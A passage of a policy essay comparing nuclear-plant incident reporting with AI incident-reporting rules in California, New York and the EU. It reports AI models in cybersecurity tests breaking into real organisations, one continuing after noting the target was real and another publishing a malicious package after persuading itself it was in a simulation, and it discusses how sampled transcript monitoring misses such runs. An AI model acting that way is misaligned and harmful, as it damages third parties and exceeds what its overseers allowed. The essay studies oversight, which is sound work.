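If the engineers take a month longer to find the link, the Illinois deadline, New York's earliest date and the Code's latest date all move by a month. The two NRC deadlines do not change. If the lawyers take a month longer instead, only the latest dates in California and New York move. A legislature that wants prompt reports therefore has to consider which kind of delay worries it most, as well as how many days to allow.

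### Intrusions in unread transcripts

In the example, the hospital noticed the intrusion and called, but Anthropic found three intrusions in July 2026 without any such call. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Six of them, about one in 23,500, had led to break-ins at three real organisations.

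In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment.

In four of the runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program on PyPI, a public library of Python software. The program was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the program stole that company's credentials. In the last run, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target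 was real.

These runs left unusually clear evidence. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the program would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real, before persuading itself that it was in a simulation. PyPI's security systems removed the program, but nobody traced it to Anthropic as a result. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the facts had been in the company's records for roughly 12 to 16 weeks.

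Staff began looking on July 23, found suspicious transcripts and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. By July 24 they had identified all three incidents. On July 27, Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations. It reached two of them before publishing its account on July 30, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

If the incidents had been reportable and all the laws in force, reports would have been due, counting from July 24, on July 27 in New York and Illinois, July 29 under the Code and August 8 in California. Anthropic could have met every deadline and still notified the authorities roughly three months after the earliest intrusion. Under the NRC's approach, discovery might date from July 23, when staff first saw the suspicious transcripts. Stopping the tests would be good evidence that staff took the transcripts seriously. A four-hour deadline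 running from the event itself would have expired in April.

Anthropic's August 31 follow-up, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), said the company had monitored some high-risk tests, including in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If a company reviewed a random 10 percent of these runs, the chance of missing all six bad ones would be 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. With a 1 percent sample, it would be about 94 percent.

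Anthropic has since built software that monitors tests for escape attempts and unexpected internet access as they run. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. That would give a regulator a much clearer date of discovery, unless the person wrongly dismisses the alert. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about faulty training tasks. If the NRC's example of the technician applied to AI, the reporting period would start when the reviewer saw the alert, and OpenAI's period would have started in late May.

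The July review was also narrow. Staff were looking for internet access during cybersecurity tests because OpenAI had just shown that it could happen. Anthropic did not disclose until October that in May a model in another kind of test had begun filing real visa applications. OpenAI was also searching for further cases, according to a Reuters report cited in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*.

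Sometimes an organisation other than the developer holds the records of an incident. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. SB 53 does not specify whether an outside tester's knowledge counts as the developer's discovery, so a tester that is slow to tell the developer could delay the developer's report without either of them missing a deadline.

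### Making developers look

A deadline that runs from discovery never starts for a company that doesn't read its logs. Anthropic's review was voluntary, and if the intrusions had been reportable, it would have created three legal duties that Anthropic could have avoided by not looking. Counting from the event would not solve this, because all three reports would already have been overdue when staff found the transcripts, and a company in that position might prefer not to search.

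Reactor operators must test equipment on a schedule, and if a late test finds a fault, they must date the fault from the day the test was due. An AI law could similarly require developers to review the records of certain high-risk runs within, say, seven days. If a developer skipped the review, the law could treat whatever a proper review would have found as discovered on the seventh day. The report on an intrusion in April would then have been due no later than May 22, even in California. The same rule could cover outside testers. Anthropic already asks those that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to monitor each run continuously and end any that goes outside its limits.

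Such a rule would be easiest to apply to a definite sign, such as an internet connection from an environment that should be sealed. Anthropic's two-day search suggests that a large developer can quickly check many runs for that sign. The rule would be much harder to apply to deception, because a regulator would have to decide whether a proper review would have recognised it.

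## What a report contains, who reads it and what is learned from it

The LER rule specifies what a licensee must write and when. According to the eCFR, the narrative must be clear enough for someone who knows commercial nuclear plants, but not this particular one, to understand the whole event. Such a reader could be an engineer at another plant who has the same equipment and wants to know whether it could fail in the same way.

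The narrative starts with the state of the plant before the event, including any equipment already out of service that contributed to it. It gives the date and approximate time of each occurrence, the safety systems that started, and how staff discovered each failure or mistake. For each failed component, the licensee must give the cause, failure mode, mechanism and effect, if it knows them. If a valve did not open, for example, the failure mode is that it stuck shut, the mechanism might be corrosion, and the effect is that no water got through. The cause might be that somebody ordered the wrong grade of steel. If the licensee only cleaned off the corrosion, the other valves from that order could fail the same way.

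The licensee also gives the failed component's manufacturer, model number and standard industry code, which help engineers find failures of the same part at other plants. It must assess the safety consequences, including which other equipment could have done the failed component's job.

The LER must also describe corrective actions, list earlier similar events at the same plant, and name someone who can answer questions. If an event is unusually complex or significant, the NRC can demand more information in writing.

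### A reactor trip in Texas

At 11:20 p.m. on June 17, 2026, a fire-suppression system sprayed water on a main transformer at South Texas Project Unit 2, which was at full power. An operator saw no smoke or fire and turned off the water. Five minutes later, protective relays disconnected the unit's main and auxiliary transformers, and the reactor scrammed. The unit lost part of its outside power supply. Two emergency diesel generators and all four auxiliary feedwater pumps started. STP Nuclear Operating Company, which runs the plant, gave this account 57 days later in its *Licensee Event Report 2026-001-00* (2026).

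The company completed its telephone report to the NRC 2 hours and 13 minutes after the scram. Such calls contain much less information than an LER. When the same unit scrammed in November 2025, the caller gave the time, the power level and the immediate cause, which was again a transformer lockout. The caller also reported that all the control rods had gone in, that one chiller was out for planned maintenance, and how the plant was removing its remaining heat. The full text, in the NRC's *Event Notification Report for November 21, 2025* (2025), doesn't explain why the transformer locked out.

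The 2026 LER covers a second event, two hours after the call. After staff restarted a reactor coolant pump, the water level in a steam generator fell below 20 percent, which started the auxiliary feedwater again. The company wrote that its operators "failed to properly control" the level. It plans to review overtime and the use of mixed crews, and to train shift managers to encourage staff to challenge one another.

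The LER also contains an unresolved contradiction. Its summary calls the spray "spurious" because there was no fire or smoke. But according to the timeline, maintenance workers later found a short circuit in the transformer's heat-sensing cable, "indicating a true thermal condition or fire". Readers can notice the contradiction because the company had to provide a detailed timeline as well as a summary.

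STP Nuclear Operating Company filed the LER before it knew why the transformers had disconnected, and promised a supplement by September 24. It also listed similar events from 2024 and 2025. With three such events in three years, bad luck is a less convincing explanation, and the earlier repairs may have missed something.

### The AI forms

SB 53 requires much less. In AGORA's copy of the law, the form for a critical safety incident has four items:

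- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- "a short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

If the Texas plant had used a form like this, it could have written that the reactor scrammed on June 17 after its transformers disconnected, and that scrams are reportable. The NRC would not have learned from the form about the operators' mistake, the damaged cable or the earlier events.

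Cal OES could probably add questions to the form, since the law only lists what it must include. But the law doesn't clearly oblige a developer to answer them, and a developer can choose whether to amend its report later. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as an approach that trusts companies to manage risks and lets government bodies verify their claims. An incident report need not mention a safeguard, so the state would struggle to use the report to verify that the safeguard works.

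The EU form is closer to an LER. The European Commission published it as a template on November 4, 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission wanted reporting to be consistent and transparent (MLex, *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, 2025). The fields follow nine items in Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025).

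The initial report covers seven of these items: the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. The other two are a root cause analysis and any related patterns. The company must record in the report any information it doesn't yet have. It may cover several similar incidents in one set of reports if it meets the deadlines for the first incident.

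A signatory of the Code must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. A company that is slow to take these measures can postpone its final report, but it has to keep sending updates. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that the template has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

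| Content | LER | SB 53 report | EU Code reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Date and approximate time of each occurrence | Date of the incident | Start and end dates |
| Account | Detailed narrative | Short statement | Chain of events |
| Cause | Cause of each failure or error, if known | Not required | Root cause analysis |
| How staff found the problem | Required | Not required | Not required |
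| Safeguards that failed | Required | Not required | Required |
| Backup that was still available | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Corrective action | Taken and planned | Not required | Taken and planned |
| Similar events | Earlier events at the same plant | Not required | Related patterns |
| Later reports | Supplement if the NRC demands one | Optional amendment | Updates and a final report |

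Two of the missing items would matter for AI. An account of how staff found the problem would help a regulator judge whether the developer's monitoring works. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. The regulator also needs to know which safeguards were still working to tell how close an incident came to being much worse.

### Explaining what a model did

The Code's root cause analysis must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs, including the inputs and any failed safeguards. It does not have to explain what happened inside the network, and developers often could not explain this.

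Even so, a developer can report many useful facts without a theory of how the model works. It can identify the exact version of the model and list the instructions, tools and permissions the model had. It can provide a log of the model's actions and mark where the model first departed from its instructions. It can also explain ordinary engineering failures. For example, engineers can usually find the software flaw that let an agent out of its sandbox, even if nobody knows why the agent tried to leave.

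Developers can also rerun the event, which a reactor operator cannot safely do. They can restore the model and a copy of its environment to the moment before it misbehaved, run it several hundred times, then change one condition and repeat the test. Suppose an agent attacks an outside server in 60 of 200 runs when its task is impossible, but in only 4 of 200 when it can complete the task. That would be good evidence that the impossible task contributed to the attack, even if nobody understands the mechanism.

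Reruns can mislead, however, because the model may behave differently if it detects that it is in a test, and the copy may lack something that mattered in the original event. A small number of reruns also can't rule out rare behaviour. If a developer fixes the problem and then sees no attacks in 200 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent (at 95 percent confidence), or about 15,000 attacks in a million runs.

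A model's written reasoning is another source of evidence. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that the system it was attacking was real, which makes it hard to argue that the model had failed to notice. But written reasoning can omit or misstate what caused an action. Investigators can also study the network's internal activity, although they have no standard method that would settle a disputed case.

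A good report would therefore separate what the developer has reproduced, what it infers and what it cannot explain. The LER rule already requires licensees to give causes only "if known". But engineers expect to eventually find out why a transformer disconnected, while an AI developer may never find the cause of its model's behaviour.

### Who can read the reports

The NRC publishes event notifications and licensee event reports (LERs). Hope Creek, a nuclear plant in New Jersey, lost all outside power during a winter storm on February 23, 2026, and its reactor shut down rapidly. The plant called the NRC 53 minutes later, and the NRC told other federal agencies, including FEMA, the emergency management agency. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for February 24, 2026* (2026) contains the caller's account. The NRC then began a special inspection because problems in the plant's switchyard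 had caused the power loss.

The NRC also publishes corrections. Its *Event Notification Report for May 12, 2024* (2024) includes one from the South Texas plant. After a scram in May 2024, the plant first reported that a relief valve had failed to open automatically. Ten days later, it explained that the pressure had never reached the 1,225 pounds per square inch at which the valve should open.

Some readers follow these events for practical reasons. *South Texas 2 trips offline, unscheduled outage underway* (2026), a thread on the nuclear workers' website NukeWorker, quoted the notification of the June scram and also gave local pay and lodging rates.

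California's public records law does not cover SB 53 reports, but under the act, as copied in AGORA, Cal OES or the Attorney General may send them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must strongly consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The act does not name other AI developers or outside researchers as recipients.

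Cal OES will send its yearly anonymised summary to the Legislature and the Governor. Few companies train frontier models, so unless a summary of two or three incidents is vague, readers could probably work out which companies were involved.

The EU does not require publication either. Article 55 of the AI Act applies the Act's confidentiality rules to information that providers submit. The Commission did not publish OpenAI's report on the German wiki incident.

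### For and against confidentiality

The best argument for keeping AI incident reports confidential is that they may contain instructions for causing another incident. Someone who reads about a faulty valve in a nuclear plant still needs access to the plant to exploit it. But if a report includes text that bypasses a model's safeguards, anyone with an account can try it immediately, and it may also work on other companies' models.

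Companies may also write less candidly if they expect journalists, competitors and lawyers to read the report. A root cause analysis could help somebody sue the company that wrote it. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal notes that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. Reports may also contain trade secrets or users' private conversations.

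*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and concludes that few try to promote both learning and accountability. People are less willing to share their mistakes with an agency that can fine them. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups, including pilots, dispatchers and mechanics. The nuclear industry also has a confidential channel through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities founded in 1979 to share experience and evaluate one another's plants.

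But other developers can't learn from a report they never see. Anthropic looked for intrusions by its own models after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. A confidential report to Cal OES would not have prompted that search unless someone had passed the warning on. Publication also lets outsiders check the regulator's decisions. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had not made the attack public, people could not have questioned California's view that it was not reportable.

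Outsiders may also have information to add. The same paper cites a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Air traffic staff had contributed 7 percent of the reports in the federal database and added details to another 7 percent that came from other sources. Independent databases of AI incidents can't easily replace official reports, because they often lack the information needed to learn from an incident.

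The risk of copycat attacks is a good reason to withhold certain details, or to delay publication until companies have fixed the flaw, but not to withhold the whole report. SB 53's rules for safety frameworks are a suitable model. Under them, a developer may redact sensitive passages from the published version, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. California could apply the same rules to incident reports.

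### How the NRC ranks precursors

A regulator that receives hundreds of reports needs to know which matter most. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in 1979 to find the events that came closest to damaging a reactor core. Analysts screen LERs and put the more serious events into a computer model of the plant. The model contains the sequences of failures that could lead to core damage, with a probability for each step.

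For an event that disturbs the plant, such as a loss of grid power, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the core would have been damaged given the failures that happened. They treat equipment that failed as certain to fail. They give equipment that worked its usual probability of failure, because otherwise the calculated chance of core damage would be zero for every event that ended safely.

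Suppose a plant with two emergency diesel generators loses power from the grid. Each generator has a 3 percent chance of failing. If both fail, there is a 2 percent chance that staff cannot restore power or cool the core some other way in time. These numbers are invented, and a real model has thousands of sequences.

- Both diesels available at the start: 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.02 = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 56,000
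- One diesel already out of service: 1 × 0.03 × 0.02 = 6 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 1,700

Losing one train makes core damage about 33 times more likely. The first figure assumes that the diesels fail independently. Adding a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single cause disables both roughly doubles that figure, to 3.8 × 10⁻⁵. This is one reason the NRC wants reports of single causes that affect several trains.

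An event generally counts as a precursor if the probability is at least 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. The threshold can be higher for scrams and other disturbances, which keeps routine shutdowns off the list. An event at 10⁻³ or above is a significant precursor. Both results in the example are between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³.

Analysts can also rank a fault that never caused an event. Suppose one diesel was out of service for 30 days, during which the grid worked normally, and the plant loses grid power on average 0.03 times a year. The increase in the probability of core damage is the chance of losing the grid in those 30 days, multiplied by the extra risk from the missing diesel:

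0.03 × (30 ÷ 365) × (6 × 10⁻⁴ − 1.8 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁶

The fault is just above the threshold for a precursor. If it had lasted ten days, the result would have been about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is too low to count. The LER requirements on dates, repair times and backup equipment help supply the information for these calculations.

The NRC uses similar methods to grade plants' violations. For example, it rated poor maintenance of an emergency feedwater pump at the Virgil C. Summer plant "white" (low safety significance), according to the NRC's *2026 Reactor Actions* (2026).

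### Why AI incidents have no comparable ranking

Reactor analysts agree that the outcome to measure is core damage. AI could contribute to very different disasters, including a pandemic, an attack on a power grid or a permanent loss of control over a model, and each would need its own analysis of how an incident could escalate. There is no agreed list of the steps between an agent's escape from a sandbox and any of these disasters.

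Analysts of AI incidents also lack reliable failure rates for safeguards. Nuclear plants regularly test their emergency diesel generators, so engineers have decades of results from similar machines. An AI safeguard that works well against one model may work badly against the next, or fail as soon as someone finds a new way around it. An AI agent trying to escape may also attack several safeguards in turn, so analysts can't safely assume that the failures are independent and multiply their rates.

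Suppose analysts nevertheless tried to rank an escape by estimating the probability that three further steps would follow: the agent obtains powerful credentials, staff fail to stop it, and it causes a catastrophe. If they could establish only that each step had a probability between 0.001 and 0.1, the combined probability could be anywhere from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³. On the NRC's scale, that ranges from far too small to count as a precursor up to a significant precursor.

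A regulator could still sort incidents more roughly, by how many safeguards had failed, which ones were left, and whether anyone had tested those against the model involved. It would review an escape contained by a single untested safeguard before one contained by three tested safeguards. This would help a small staff decide what to read first, though it wouldn't give the probability of a catastrophe. The reports would have to list the remaining safeguards, which neither California's form nor the Code requires.

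### The warning from Davis-Besse

On September 24, 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost feedwater to one of its steam generators. A relief valve at the top of the pressurizer, the tank that controls pressure in the reactor's cooling system, opened and stuck, letting cooling water escape. Steam formed elsewhere in the system and pushed water up into the pressurizer. The instruments showed the water level there rising, so the operators thought the system had plenty of water and turned off the emergency cooling pumps. After about 20 minutes, they realised that the relief valve was open and stopped the leak by closing another valve. The reactor had been at only 9 percent power, and the core was undamaged.

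Eighteen months later, the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also saw a high water level and cut back the emergency cooling. But their reactor had been running at nearly full power, the leak continued for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

The NRC and the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, both knew about the 1977 event. Joseph Kelly, an engineer at the company, proposed new instructions for operators that November. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, warned that the same mistake at full power could damage the fuel. Colleagues worried that the new instructions might lead operators to overfill the cooling system. The company had not settled the question or sent new instructions to the plants by the time of the accident at Three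 Mile Island. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, had pursued safety concerns about Davis-Besse for months and took them to two of the agency's commissioners six days before the accident.

The precursor program later ranked the Davis-Besse event among the most serious in its records. A high ranking in 1977 might have drawn more attention to it, but somebody would still have had to tell operators at other plants to keep the pumps running. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC created an office to analyse operating experience. Its first director was Carlyle Michelson, an engineer who had already warned that a small leak could produce a misleading water level. The NRC can also send notices to all its licensees, as it did in 1985 about the sticking control rods.

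SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' reports, but the reporting section does not require it to warn other developers. The Code lets a signatory recommend that the authorities act, for example by warning other companies, but does not oblige the authorities to do so. A warning could be short and need not help an attacker. One issued in late May 2026 might have said that agents in a sealed test had reached the internet through a shared internal service, and that other developers should check their own tests. Anthropic might then have begun its search two months earlier.

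## How missing reports are found, and what too many reports cost

The NRC keeps resident inspectors at operating nuclear plants, so it does not depend entirely on operators to tell it when something has gone wrong. Under 10 CFR 50.70, a licensee must give these inspectors office space, access to its records and the same immediate access to the plant that a regular employee has. The licensee may not warn its staff that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks it to.

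An operator that wanted to hide an event would also have to keep it out of the plant's own records. Staff log when equipment goes in and out of service, and they enter problems, including small ones, in a corrective action programme that tracks each one until it is fixed. Suppose the logs show that an emergency diesel generator was out of service for five days at a plant whose technical specifications allow three. If no licensee event report (LER) arrives within 60 days, an inspector who has read the logs can ask why. Inspectors can also examine events that the operator decided not to report. Workers can take concerns straight to the NRC, and 10 CFR 50.7 forbids employers to punish them for it.

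The NRC's Enforcement Policy divides reporting violations into four severity levels and lists failure to make a report under 10 CFR 50.72 or 50.73 as an example of the lowest, which usually brings no fine. If the operator corrects the problem, and the failure was neither wilful nor repeated, the NRC normally only records it in a public inspection report. In serious cases, the agency can impose large fines. The Atomic Energy Act allows $100,000 per violation per day, which inflation adjustments have raised to more than $300,000.

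In an early case, the NRC proposed in April 1980 to fine the manufacturer Babcock & Wilcox $100,000 for failing to report safety information before the accident at Three Mile Island. The case concerned the warnings that followed the 1977 event at Davis-Besse. The company had broken a separate duty that requires suppliers as well as operators to report safety defects. The case shows a limit of resident inspection, because inspectors at a plant are unlikely to find a memo in a manufacturer's office.

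### Finding an unreported AI incident

None of the AI laws puts a government inspector inside a developer's offices. A regulator that suspects a missing report has to rely on employees, outsiders or its own requests for information.

SB 53 protects employees who tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. But it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer who noticed that a model had faked its safety tests might not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law mainly protects people who report lawbreaking, and a developer probably would not break the law by keeping quiet about the faked tests. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel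 for anonymous reports and to give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The EU's AI Office opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. The EU directive that protects them has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

Members of the public can report incidents to Cal OES, but they normally see only the effects. Hugging Face could not tell whose model had attacked it, and nobody outside a company can see a model deceive the company's engineers on a private server. The German wiki was an exception because the agents' edits were public.

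The AI Office has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the office about the model's provider, and the Commission's scientific panel can alert the office to a systemic risk. The office can act without an incident report, as it did when it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, but it still has to know roughly what to ask for. A resident inspector may notice something odd while reading a log for another reason, and the office can't easily do that through written requests from Brussels.

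### The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers have voluntarily given outsiders access. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. METR is one of the nonprofits that had investigated OpenAI's agents. Anthropic compared the six to resident bank examiners. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

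OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

These assessors could well discover an incident that the company had missed or kept quiet about. Someone with an employee's access might have found the break-ins recorded in Anthropic's transcripts, which went unread for months. Comparing the assessors to bank examiners is too generous, though, because, unlike examiners, they do not work for the regulator. None of the AI laws requires them to tell a regulator what they find, or requires companies to keep them on.

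The limits at OpenAI could matter more. If an assessor has agreed to study how a model reasons, the model's escape from an unrelated test environment may be outside the scope. A publication delay of a few weeks would also far exceed New York's 72-hour deadline. The assessors are therefore useful for checking what a company says about itself, but they are a poor replacement for a duty to report.

### What a developer could pay

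The penalties differ far more than the definitions of an incident. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. In New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so for a breach of the Act or for incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests.

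For a company with yearly sales of $10 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for one violation. California's penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so SB 53 sets no fine for a smaller one that fails to report an incident.

A fine deters a company from withholding a report only if the company thinks it might be caught. If it put the chance at one in ten, the expected cost of California's maximum fine of $1 million would be $100,000, which many companies would pay to avoid a week of bad press. The NRC rarely fines anyone for a missed LER, but operators know that an inspector has an office on site and can read their logs.

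### Why the NRC cut its own list in 2000

An operator worried about missing a report may send too many. It can report an event to be safe and retract the report later, but filing and retracting both take work, and the NRC has to read the reports it receives.

By the late 1990s, the NRC had concluded that its rules required many reports about events with little or no bearing on safety. Its *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) set out amendments to cut those reports and to base each deadline on how soon the agency would need the information. The amendments took effect in January 2001.

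One change removed the duty to report any condition outside the plant's design basis, the set of requirements its design has to meet. The NRC had planned to replace it with a duty to report a significantly degraded component if similar components might have the same problem. Most commenters objected strongly, saying that nobody could apply "significantly degraded" consistently and that operators would have to screen every failure of a single part. The NRC then narrowed the proposal to the present rule, which requires a report when a single cause could have stopped trains in different systems from doing their job. It expected this wording to produce fewer reports than the old rule.

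A second dispute was over which protective systems' startups plants should have to report. The old rule covered any "engineered safety feature", and most commenters wanted each plant to use the list of such features in its own safety analysis report. The NRC refused because the label was unreliable. Several plants did not apply it to their emergency diesel generators, which matter a great deal in an accident, while most applied it to ventilation systems that matter much less. Auxiliary feedwater did the same job at old and new plants, but only the newer documents listed it as an engineered safety feature.

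So the NRC wrote its own list and adjusted it in response to comments. It left out the less important ventilation systems and some backup generators. The list would require some operators to report more, but the NRC expected the total number of reports to fall.

The amendments also changed the deadlines. The NRC kept the four-hour deadline for events that might require it to respond fairly quickly, such as by partly activating its response plan or answering a worried public. It allowed eight hours for events that might require it to act within about a day, such as by starting a special inspection. It extended the deadline for LERs from 30 days to 60.

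### The industry's petition of 2018

In August 2018, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to abolish all telephone reports of non-emergency events. Operators would still have reported declared emergencies by telephone and submitted written LERs. The NRC's *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021) describes the petition, the public comments and the agency's answers. Of the 16 comments, 11, all from NEI or reactor operators, supported the petition. One supported it in part, two opposed it, and two were off topic.

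NEI mainly argued that the calls are redundant because operators already tell resident inspectors about such events, and the inspectors can tell their managers. The NRC replied that operators do this voluntarily and that inspectors are not always on site. If a reactor scrammed on a Friday night, the inspector might not hear until Monday. The agency's operations centre is staffed around the clock and records its calls. NRC staff added in *Petition for Rulemaking and Rulemaking Plan on Immediate Notification Requirements* (2020) that an operator could change or drop a voluntary practice without telling the agency, and that the agency could do nothing about it.

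NEI also argued that the calls distract key people while they are dealing with an event. One industry commenter estimated that each licensee does 30 to 40 evaluations a year that end in a decision not to call. Another blamed words such as "seriously", "significantly" and "could" for long arguments within the company or with the NRC. The agency accepted that some triggers, such as the one for unanalyzed conditions, take work to apply. Others take almost none, such as the one for press releases, because a company knows when it is about to issue one.

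The call takes little time. PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual* gives the agency's 2026 estimate of 563 responses and 281.5 hours a year, or half an hour per response, for the worksheets that callers from all kinds of facility can use. Most of the work of a non-emergency report is therefore probably in deciding whether to make it.

Better guidance can reduce excess reporting without changing the rule. Operators once made hundreds of calls a year about major losses of their ability to respond to an emergency. After the NRC endorsed more specific criteria in 2014, the number fell to 50 to 60 a year.

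### Did the calls ever lead to action?

NEI claimed that in almost 40 years the NRC had never acted to protect the public within hours of a non-emergency call. It added that the agency had sent inspection teams after only 1 percent of non-emergency events.

The NRC answered with a count of its reactive inspections, which it carries out in response to particular events. It carried out 140 from 2006 to 2018. The average fell from about 14 a year in the first seven years to about 7 in the last six, with 4 in 2018. The agency also gave two examples from 2015. After both reactors at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland tripped, it decided within about a day to send inspectors. When a winter storm cut off the grid supply to the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, the reactor tripped and the operator called the NRC. The operator called again about ten hours later because some systems had failed and the plant's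 response had become complicated. The NRC then began monitoring the plant from its incident response centre, although the event did not meet the criteria for an emergency.

The inspection count shows that calls can lead to inspections, but not that they have to arrive within eight hours. Pilgrim is better evidence for the deadline, because the agency changed what it was doing during the event. Even so, NEI could fairly reply that two examples are not many for a rule that old.

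The two sides also disagreed about what the public needs. NEI thought LERs were enough because they are public and much more detailed than the telephone reports. Several operators said the telephone reports contain too little detail to act on, so they relied on LERs and the industry's own database. The NRC agreed that LERs are more informative, but they can arrive two months later, and three of the types of event that trigger a telephone report don't require an LER. Two members of the public suggested cutting the LER deadline to 30 days in exchange. The NRC doubted this because operators would have less time to find the root cause.

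### The Commission's order and the six calls

On July 28, 2021, the NRC's commissioners told the staff to start work on a new rule, without granting or rejecting the petition. The staff could not make resident inspectors take over the operators' job of gathering, checking and passing on information. They also had to stop work on the rule if its costs outweighed its benefits or if the NRC would lose too much awareness of events at plants.

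The NRC staff sent the commissioners a draft in June 2024. *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants* (NRC, 2024) proposed to drop six kinds of call and keep five. Sieracki's NRC slides, *50.72 Proposed Rule*, list the same choices. The last column below shows whether the operator would still have to write an LER.

| Reason for the call | Staff proposal | LER still due? |
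|---|---|---|
| Deliberate departure from the technical specifications in an emergency | Keep | Yes |
| Start of a required shutdown | Keep | If the shutdown is completed |
| Scram during a chain reaction | Keep | Yes |
| Serious degradation | Keep, with clearer guidance | Yes |
| Unanalyzed condition | Keep, with clearer guidance | Yes |
| Real need for emergency cooling water | Drop | Yes |
| Other valid actuation | Drop | Yes |
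| Safety function that could have failed | Drop | Yes |
| News release or notice to another agency | Drop | No |
| Contaminated person sent to hospital | Drop | No |
| Major loss of emergency capability | Drop | No |

For three of the six, the NRC would still get a written account within 60 days, but neither rule would require any report for the other three. The draft would also have let operators send some of the remaining reports through a web portal instead of by telephone.

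The staff accepted that headquarters and the public would learn of some events later, and that calls no longer required would not appear on the NRC's website. They thought inspections and LERs would make up for this. They estimated the net benefit over the lifetime of the rule at $3.7 million or $4.7 million, depending on the discount rate. That is roughly $40,000 to $50,000 for each of the more than 90 operating reactors, and part of the saving would go to the NRC. This is a small sum for a company that runs a nuclear plant, but still worth saving if the reports have no use.

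One staff member formally refused to agree to the draft, arguing that it would reduce openness and move work to the resident inspectors, which the commissioners had forbidden, and that it did not fully consider new reactor designs. Another suggested keeping the three calls about safety systems but allowing more than eight hours for two of them. That would be a sensible compromise if the NRC wants to know about such events within a day or two but seldom acts the same night. This second staff member also wanted to keep the call about lost emergency capability, or at least ask the states before dropping it, because states have to protect people off the site.

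### Where the rule stands in December 2026

The draft never became a separate rule. In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, and the agency moved the reporting changes into a larger package on licensing, decommissioning and oversight. *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) shows that the NRC had closed the separate docket by February 2026.

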